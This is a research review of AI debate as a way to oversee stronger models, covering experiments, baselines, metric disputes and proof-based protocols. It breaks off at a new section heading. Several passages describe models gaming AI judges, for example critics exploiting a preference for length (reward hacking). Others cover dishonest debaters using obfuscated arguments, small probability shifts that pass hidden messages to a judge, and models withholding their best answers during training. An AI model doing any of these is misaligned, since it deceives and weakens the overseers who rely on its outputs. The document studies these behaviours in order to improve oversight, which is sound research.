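In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model attempts many tasks and an AI judge scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them, and its scores will rise while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

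Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions. A smaller model, which they never updated, judged whether each solution was correct. If the solver received reward r, the critic received 1 − r, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's bias towards longer text. Its wins therefore carried almost no information, as in the earlier case of an overly strong critic. The critic and its opponent were copies of the same model, which shows that equal ability doesn't guarantee an even contest if the judge's biases favour one role.

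The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Training with a critic then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% for ordinary AI feedback without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points.

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy declined as training continued, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the higher peak.

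Some of the stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing to prevent it. But the judge's steady performance is harder to explain by slower training if the comparison lasts long enough, and the debate runs did reach a higher peak.

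A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the solver rebut the critique compensated for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful during training than in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their models to debate. However, the word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

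### Two strong debaters and a weak judge

"Weak models supervising strong ones" usually means that the judge is weaker than both debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied this gap more widely than most studies. It used models of very different abilities as debaters and judges, with Chatbot Arena ratings as a rough measure of each model's general ability.

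Engels and colleagues found that, on a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. They expected the debaters' results not to change because debate is adversarial, so if both debaters become more persuasive, much of the extra persuasion should cancel out. They found similar patterns on two other question sets, although each had only 20 questions. On a fourth set, greater ability made little difference in either role.

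The researchers then estimated how well a chain of supervisors would work. In such a chain, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. When the strongest model was 400 rating points above the first supervisor, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three tasks, which included finding hidden flaws in code.

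Debate's success rate of 51.7%, which Elasky and colleagues cite as the highest of the four, is only 1.7 percentage points above chance. Engels and colleagues themselves point out that a judge who tossed a coin would be right in 50% of debates, while random play would almost never succeed in the other tasks. Debate's much higher figure therefore offers almost no reassurance about supervision across a 400-point gap.

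This gap is between the strongest model and the first judge, whereas the 400-point gap in the earlier skill-gap table was between two debaters. Accuracy happens to be similarly poor in both cases, but the problems are different, so neither result confirms the other.

Experiments with human judges give debate more support. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Advice from a single model produced no such improvement.

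Human judges' accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, from below chance to less than 8 points above it. The debates corrected many mistaken beliefs but did not make the judges reliable. The researchers also asked some judges about a related topic that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that topic rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports their conclusion that the benefit carries over to related topics.

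Model judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most other settings showed no gain comparable to the human one. However, these two models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less to learn from a debate than the human judges did, which may partly explain the difference in results.

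*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) also found that debate helped people. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources argued about COVID-19 claims, and the human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When models judged instead, the small Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. So a judge much less capable than the debaters did about as well as one equal to them, at least when the debaters could cite evidence.

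A weak judge did worse when it had to follow difficult reasoning. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debaters argue over general-knowledge exam questions, with no hidden text to quote, before a Claude 2 judge. The judge was no more accurate than when it answered alone, and the researchers suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related idea from earlier work, that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability.

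Two strong debaters can therefore help a weak judge, especially by revealing evidence that the judge can check. But this finding is about matched debaters, and it doesn't show that the same judge could cope if one debater stayed strong and the other were as weak as the judge.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports how often the judge is right as one debater gets weaker and nothing else changes. The table sorts the studies by what differed in each.

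| Study | Mismatch | Were the debaters equal? | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, cross-play | Debater against debater | No | Which debater won |
| Khan and colleagues, self-play | Debaters against judge | Yes, copies of one model | Judge's accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues | Debaters against judge | Roughly | Judge's accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Critic against judge | Yes, one model in two roles | Judge's macro-F1 |
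| Kenton and colleagues | Critic against judge | Yes, one model in two roles | Accuracy of the trained model |
| Engels and colleagues | Debaters against judge | Treated as equal | How often the judge was right |
| Carro and colleagues | Debaters against judge | Yes, copies of one model | Judge's accuracy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters against judge | Yes, copies of one model | Judge's accuracy |

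*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. Different models that could interpret images debated the questions they disagreed about. Debate generally improved on the individual models' answers, but results got worse for pairs whose accuracy differed drastically, such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on the MME benchmark.

A harmful skill gap would produce this result, but there are other explanations. The models in each pair differed in accuracy as well as in arguing skill. Single-adviser consultancy also got worse with the same pairs, and it has no opponent, so a mismatch between opponents can't explain that decline. The weaker model may have given the judge worse information.

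A cleaner experiment would keep the judge, the questions and one debater fixed, and weaken the other debater in steps, perhaps by hiding more and more of the story from it. The debaters would argue every question twice, swapping sides, so that the weaker one defended the right answer half the time.

The researchers would need to report the judge's accuracy separately for debates in which the weaker debater defends the wrong answer and those in which it defends the right one. Accuracy should rise in the first group, because the stronger debater is right and wins easily, and fall in the second. An experiment that weakened only the dishonest side would make debate look better as that side got worse, much as concessions do.

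If the truth advantage stays at 200 points, the skill-gap model predicts that a 400-point gap between the debaters will reduce the judge's overall accuracy from 76% to about 60%. With the 350-point advantage implied by the human judges' results, accuracy should fall from 88% to about 71%. If experiments showed that accuracy hardly fell, either the truth advantage would have to be growing with the gap or judges would have to be discounting the difference in skill. Either would seriously weaken the case against trusting wins over weak debaters.

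A first version of this test may not require new debates. To calculate separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers, Khan and colleagues had to record how often each debater won when it argued for the correct answer. The judge's accuracy in any pairing is the average of the two debaters' win rates in those cases. The tournament's records should therefore contain the judge's accuracy for all 40 pairings, including the three in which one side won more than 80% of the time.

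## How weak baselines make debate look better

An accuracy figure for debate is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers test a second method, called a baseline, on the same questions and report debate's lead over it. If the baseline is weak, that lead is little evidence that debate helps judges find the truth. Quanta Magazine, for example, contrasted the 76% accuracy of model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments with 54% in "debate-free tests". How impressive that lead is depends on what information the judges had in those tests.

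### A consultant who is wrong half the time

The usual baseline is single-adviser consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, but everyday chatbots aren't instructed to defend wrong answers half the time.

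In consultancy, the judge hears a case for only one answer. The consultant is right half the time, so a judge who tends to agree with the consultant will score close to 50%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 22 wrong answers in every 100, which capped its accuracy at 78%. They add that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which lowers the cap to 60%. Some of debate's lead over such a baseline comes from having a second speaker, since the judge can't agree with both.

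Carro and colleagues still used this kind of baseline in October 2026. Their judges were right 51.25% of the time before hearing from the consultant and 48.75% afterwards, so any real improvement from debate would have looked good by comparison.

Researchers assign wrong answers because they want to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A lead over consultancy shows that debate does better than this worst case, but not that it is the best way to use the models.

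### Letting the judge answer alone

The simplest baseline is to ask the judge the question directly, without advisers. This controls for what the judge already knows. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

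Debate beat standard consultancy on every type of task. Its record against direct answering was mixed.

| Type of task | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Reading questions, with the article hidden from the judge | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better |
| Text questions with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic | Better for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
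| Questions with images | No significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge tested |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the text questions, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Those two judges gained little or nothing from debate. On the reading questions, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate gave judges some of the information the experiment had withheld, which is useful only if the judge really can't read the source.

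In debate's defence, the researchers suspect that training had prepared these models much better for answering questions than for judging debates. They suggest training judges for the task before drawing firm conclusions.

A related baseline shows the judge the proposed answers but none of the arguments. Elasky and Nakasako tested this baseline in February 2026 on coding and reasoning tasks, with models that chose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the answers alone matched or beat both debate and consultancy. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading a debate strengthened this tendency.

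### Hearing both sides without a debate

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two cases, and can read each side's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two new baselines.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears the case for each answer in a separate session, and the researchers average its confidence across the sessions. This controls for a general tendency to agree. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in answer A after hearing the case for A, and 70% confident in B after hearing the case for B. In single consultancy, it would agree with the consultant both times and be right once. In ensembled consultancy, its average confidence in A is (80 + 30)/2, or 55%, so the final verdict is A.

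In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. This baseline also controls for the benefit of comparing the cases side by side.

The experiment used 433 difficult reading questions. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, trained to persuade the judge. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it agreeing too readily. The "easier" questions in the table are the 66% that the debate model answered correctly before it was trained to win.

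| Method | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases, together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both cases, together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points but led double consultancy by only about two. Almost all of that smaller lead came from the harder questions, where supervisors most need help. Even this lead may not be due to the debaters' replies to each other, because the debaters had trained in debates, while all three baselines used the same consultant model, trained only for single consultancy.

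Debate still differed from consultancy in one way when the baselines were stronger. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as training made the debaters more skilled, but more skilled consultants did not make the judge more accurate under any of the three consultancy methods. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start of training. Consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though this decline was barely significant, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first.

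The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. When Arnesen and colleagues tried an untrained GPT-4o as judge, its win rates correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

This trend is better evidence for debate than the nine-point lead, because it concerns what happens as models improve. It still doesn't show that debaters need to answer each other. Nobody trained a model to win at double consultancy, and doing so might have taught it the same good habits as debate training. A one-round debate, which was as accurate as two rounds, has the same format as double consultancy. The benefit may therefore come from competing against another case during training.

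### Letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected to assigning the model an answer to defend. In open consultancy, the model chooses its answer, writes a justification, and receives a reward that depends on how convincing a non-expert finds it. This removes the handicap of having to defend false answers. If the truth is usually easier to defend, even a deceptive model gets more reward by choosing it. After training, the user takes the model's choice as the answer.

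Open consultancy can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the right answer is slightly more convincing on average, but wins only 52% of debates because the judge is so inconsistent. In open consultancy, a model that has learned which side tends to be more convincing will pick the right answer every time. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with suitable training, would beat both debate and standard consultancy on the reading test that Khan and colleagues used.

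The argument fails on questions where the false answer is easier to defend, because the model will choose the false answer every time. One researcher replied that a consultant could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and that a judge needs to compare the two arguments to see which is wrong. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought it was an open question when, and on which tasks, this would start to matter.

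Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a version without training by reusing the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. In their first results, weak judges were less accurate than if they had simply trusted the consultant, as Roger pointed out when the work appeared. The researchers checked their code and found that they had selected consultancies using the weak judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges were about as accurate as the consultant answering alone, and more accurate than they were with debate. The researchers still scored the judge's verdict instead of the consultant's choice because they wanted to know what feedback a model would receive in training.

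The corrected results don't show that open consultancy is the better way to supervise a model. The consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so a judge who always agreed would score 84% and catch none of its mistakes. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong choice in a debate than in open consultancy, though they were also somewhat more likely to reject a right one. Debate is therefore better at exposing a model's errors, but open consultancy may be the better way to get answers from a model that is usually right.

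### The dispute over macro-F1

The choice of score can also weaken a baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, compared debate with open consultancy and scored the judge by macro-F1. It averages two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, each calculated as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Julian Michael, who worked on several earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, so consultancy might score lower than debate even if judges learned nothing from the debates.

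Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and two judges guess at random. The first approves half of the answers and the second approves 90%. Both are correct 50% of the time.

| | Approves half | Approves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| F1 for right answers | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

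The first judge scores about ten points higher, even though neither judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The bias is real, although Michael's example put the second judge's score at 0.18, which is too low for macro-F1.

Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite bias in their experiments, because most of the proposed answers were right. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who approves every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

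They then calculated how much of debate's lead the bias could explain. In the Qwen3.5-122B coding experiment, the judge approved 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. A judge that approved answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but debate's actual lead was 14 points.

The researchers also used Youden's J, the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved. This measure averages zero for any judge that approves answers at random. Debate's advantage remained significant in all five model pairings where they had reported a benefit. Michael was right that the metric is biased, but the bias does not explain the result. It does affect how large the benefit looks. In the Qwen coding experiment, debate raised plain accuracy by only 7.6 points.

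The case for debate weakens even more when the baseline is a judge who sees only the proposed answer. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, so debate's lead over consultancy came from the consultant making the judge worse. For the larger Qwen pairing, changing the baseline from consultancy to the answer alone cut debate's lead on mathematics from 15.5 points to 4.9.

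### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair baseline gives the judge the same information as debate does. If debaters can reveal passages from a hidden text, the baseline should let the judge see evidence for both answers, as double consultancy does. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* applies a similar rule to a task in which a judge classifies an image after seeing 4 of its 36 squares. Every method gets the same budget for selecting what the judge sees.

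The baseline should also use as much computation as the debate, since a debate takes two speakers and a consultancy only one. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that produced and defended its own answer. This made no significant difference in one coding pairing and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points in another, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain debate's advantage there. But extra computation can be used in other ways, such as majority voting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that debate among models did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

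The baseline's instructions also need as much care as those for debate. In the Qwen coding experiment, the original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to demand proof of any error. Removing those and similar instructions raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 and barely changed the debate score, so debate's lead roughly halved. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters, the lead was only 3.3 points.

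The best argument for assigning wrong answers half the time is that it fixes the judge's prior odds. A researcher who had used this design replied to Roger that it starts both methods from the same point, so any gain in accuracy measures what the judge learned. Suppose a debate's verdict is right 76% of the time whichever answer is true, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. A judge who starts at even odds improves from 50% to 76% accuracy. A judge who already knows that the model's answers are right 90% of the time ends up 97% confident in the model's answer when the verdict supports it and 74% confident when it doesn't. Either way the judge should accept the model's answer, so accuracy stays at 90% and the same debate appears worthless. Researchers should therefore compare open consultancy with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

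No single score suits every purpose, but researchers can avoid much of the argument over metrics by reporting how often the judge approves correct answers and how often it approves wrong ones. With those two rates and the share of answers that are correct, readers can calculate accuracy, macro-F1 or Youden's J.

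## Debate rules for an honest side with less computing power

Better baselines show how much a debate helped its judge, but they don't help an honest debater who is outmatched. Some researchers have tried to help that debater by changing the rules so that the result depends more on who is right and less on who is stronger. Their work is mostly mathematical. Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every possible opponent, but only if the debaters and the question meet its assumptions.

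### Optimal play in the original theory

Irving and colleagues claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. To support this, they proved that a limited judge who watches two perfect players debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This takes about 40 rounds.

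The judge's work is easy, but Bob has to know in every round which half contains the false count, and he may have to count the primes himself. The theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so he can always do this. A real Bob would sometimes point to the wrong half, and Alice would win with a false answer. Irving and colleagues accept that the debaters must be roughly matched, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.

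Their image experiment also used nearly perfect players. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its bright pixels. With pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing three pixels each, and neither could fake a pixel. When the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge named any wrong digit, the honest player won on 74.4%.

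The commitment rule alone therefore gave the honest player an extra 14.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that rules can favour the truth. But the same search program, rather than a trained model, chose both players' moves, using 10,000 simulations per move and full access to the judge. The experiment shows that truth was an advantage in this game when the players were equally strong, but it didn't test a weaker honest player.

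### Flaws that neither side can find

Equal strength is not always enough for the honest side to win either. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that must contain a flaw, but neither side can find it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the dishonest debater can make them without knowing which. The honest debater can't find out without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time.

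The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that primality proofs are much easier to check than factoring claims. But they ran debates between people about physics problems, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build a false argument of this kind for every question they studied.

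A debater can build an argument by first finding a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, the argument will end up relying on false claims, but the debater won't know which ones.

Checking a few steps of an argument doesn't help a judge much. Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will find no error 99.9% of the time, and a sound argument would pass the same check every time, so passing gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.001 in favor of the argument being sound. The honest debater is as capable as the liar here, but it is a weak opponent because it lacks the information it needs to win.

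### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the search for a hidden flaw by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument. In the simplest version:

1. The debaters and the judge agree on a procedure for reaching the answer.
2. Alice carries it out and records every step.
3. Bob reads the record and either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
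4. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins; otherwise Alice wins.

If the procedure has T steps, an honest debater needs computing time of order T log T, only a little more than it takes to carry out the procedure once. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. An honest debater who follows the prescribed strategy always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the honest debater can check every step.

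In this case the honest side can be far weaker than its opponent, as long as it can check the whole record, but Bob still loses if he overlooks the false step.

Human judgements also vary, and a second version of the debate allows for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out as flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least three debates in five, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

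This version requires that small changes in individual judgements not change the final answer much. If no judgement's probability changes by more than ε, the final answer's probability must change by less than K times ε, for some modest K. The number of judgements is constant but not small. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, though a practical version might need far fewer.

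More basically, Alice may be unable to write out the argument. An AI may reach its answer by a short route that people can't follow, while a version they could check would be too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives this as a reason to return to debates that split a claim into parts and explore only some of them, but such debates bring back the problem of hidden flaws.

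### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the original claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into parts.
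3. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, including how the parts depend on one another. If these new estimates imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses points if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one part, and they repeat the process with more points at stake. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

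Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose she splits a false claim into 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say the whole claim is false and that each part is 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one part is false. Whichever part Alice chooses, Bob is probably wrong by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. This moves the burden of finding an error from Bob to Alice.

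An honest Alice is guaranteed a positive average score against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of studies support a drug and the claim is that most do, and 99 when a proof has 99 steps that must all hold. If the debate has d levels of splitting, Alice's guaranteed average score is 1/ρ^(d+1).

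If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can hold her average score to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin of error. Bob's computation is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps, where q is the number of parts in each split and n is the length of the question. Each step may consult Alice's own model.

An honest Bob therefore needs more computing power than Alice. The term 2^(3q) is 64 when Alice splits each claim into two parts, but about a billion when she splits it into ten. The margin η must also be smaller than the score an honest Alice would earn. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that score is 1/4,096, so 1/η² must exceed 16 million. This is still better than requiring Bob to find a flaw when doing so may be practically impossible, but the amount of computation is manageable only for stable arguments with few parts and few levels.

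In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that the guarantee depends on the estimator knowing what the prover knows, and should not hold if the prover is a stronger or very different model. The rules can therefore protect an honest prover from a stronger estimator, but they can't protect an honest estimator when the prover is stronger.

Beth Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original work with Christiano. The rules reject long arguments that depend on every step, including honest ones. Three of the 2025 paper's authors found an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability.

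### Picking parts at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires less work from Bob. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the way the parts support the conclusion, and Alice loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

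The main theorem is that if Alice's answer is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever strategy she uses. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a stable enough argument and answer all its parts. This guarantee applies to every individual question, unlike the prover–estimator guarantee, which holds on average.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the majority decides. If the majority is really against her, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob will find a wrong one more than a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she claims only 50 supporting studies, one mistake is enough to change the result, and Bob may have just a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The table extends these examples to debates with three levels of splitting.

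| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 parts are true, and the majority decides | About 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 parts are true, and the majority decides | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 370,000 |
| All 99 parts must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

Bob doesn't need to know which parts are false. If Alice survives 191 debates with the most stable argument, the likelihood ratio in her favour is at least 20, even though Bob can't tell a good study from a bad one. Many wins over this unskilled opponent are strong evidence because the rules, unlike those of an ordinary debate, guarantee a minimum chance of catching a wrong answer.

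Li and colleagues also proved that no other debate rules can do much better for the same fragile argument if the debaters and judge can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them. Under any rules, reliably finding a flaw then takes on the order of ρ^d judgements, including any that Bob makes by predicting what a person would say.

### Correct verdicts and hidden messages

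A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who proves that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance is to blame. Nobody tests that suggestion, because the judge never asked about the cause.

Holland and colleagues studied the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. She can shift every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden fact. They proved that if Δ is less than about 1/(2,400K), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the agreed procedure, followed honestly, supports her claim. Over T rounds, the information she passes on grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until she has revealed the hidden fact. At K = 1, ignoring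 constants, revealing the fact would take millions of rounds, so the result is mainly a concern for very long debates.

A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds. This exposes consistent shifts about √W times smaller than a one-round check can, but the judge has to check more steps. A debater who makes shifts large enough for this check to detect wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest debater still wins at least three in five.

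### Debaters that have to learn

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but debaters still have to learn them through training. The proof for prover–estimator debate constructs Bob using a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the true answers. Irving and colleagues had already warned that training might cycle. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, after which one could start lying again and win because training had left its opponent weak.

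Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a simple example of this kind of failure. A proposer must learn which of two answers is right and which of two arguments proves it. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and an argument that the responder could refute. The responder never refutes it, so the proposer wins every round and has no reason to change. Over T rounds, the proposer on average gives at least T/4 wrong answers but loses at most 1.5 rounds.

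If the responder is judged only by its worst possible losses, every strategy looks equally good, because against a perfect proposer it loses every round whatever it says. Lechner and colleagues suggest measuring its regret instead, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. In their example, judging the responder by regret reduces the average number of wrong answers to at most 1.5. In another example, however, opponents who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

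A judge's errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to k times d if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. These are worst cases, and language models may do better. But the guarantees for the other protocols also depend on reliable human judgements, so even a small error rate could matter.

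A model might also hold back deliberately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls for evidence that a model isn't passing up substantial reward during training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a related open problem, which is how to stop debaters from withholding their best answers to keep training from reinforcing those answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) leaves open whether real language models would achieve the savings in human effort that theory predicts.

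The rules proposed by Li and colleagues depend least on successful training. Bob only does a calculation and then makes a random choice, so a fixed program could play his part, and the guarantee against wrong answers holds for any Alice, even a badly trained one. Prover–estimator debate needs a Bob trained to respond well to the particular Alice he faces, so its guarantee is much less secure for real models. Both sets of rules still need an honest Alice who can find stable arguments, and neither paper measures how often a language model can do that on the questions people would want to use debate for.

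## How a rating depends on the opponents faced

Debate researchers change the rules to make an uneven contest more informative, while model arenas allow uneven contests and use ratings to correct for them afterwards. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a ranking of models on industrial maintenance, notes that wins against weak opponents add less to a model's rating. This is the best reply to the complaint that a model can climb a ranking by beating such opponents.

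Suppose model X wins 90% of its games against opponents rated 1000, and model Y wins 60% against opponents rated 1400. X has the higher win rate, but its results imply a rating of 1382, compared with 1470 for Y.

An Elo system makes the same correction game by game. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the update rule as

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where R is the player's old rating, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the ratings predicted, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. If K is 16, a player gains 8 points for beating an equal, 14.5 for beating someone 400 points stronger, and only 1.5 for beating someone 400 points weaker. Losing to that weaker opponent costs 14.5 points. A player who wins exactly as often as the ratings predict gains nothing on average, so easy wins don't add up to a high rating.

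The reply works if there are enough games to measure each gap and one number per player is enough to predict who beats whom, but either condition can fail.

### Lopsided games

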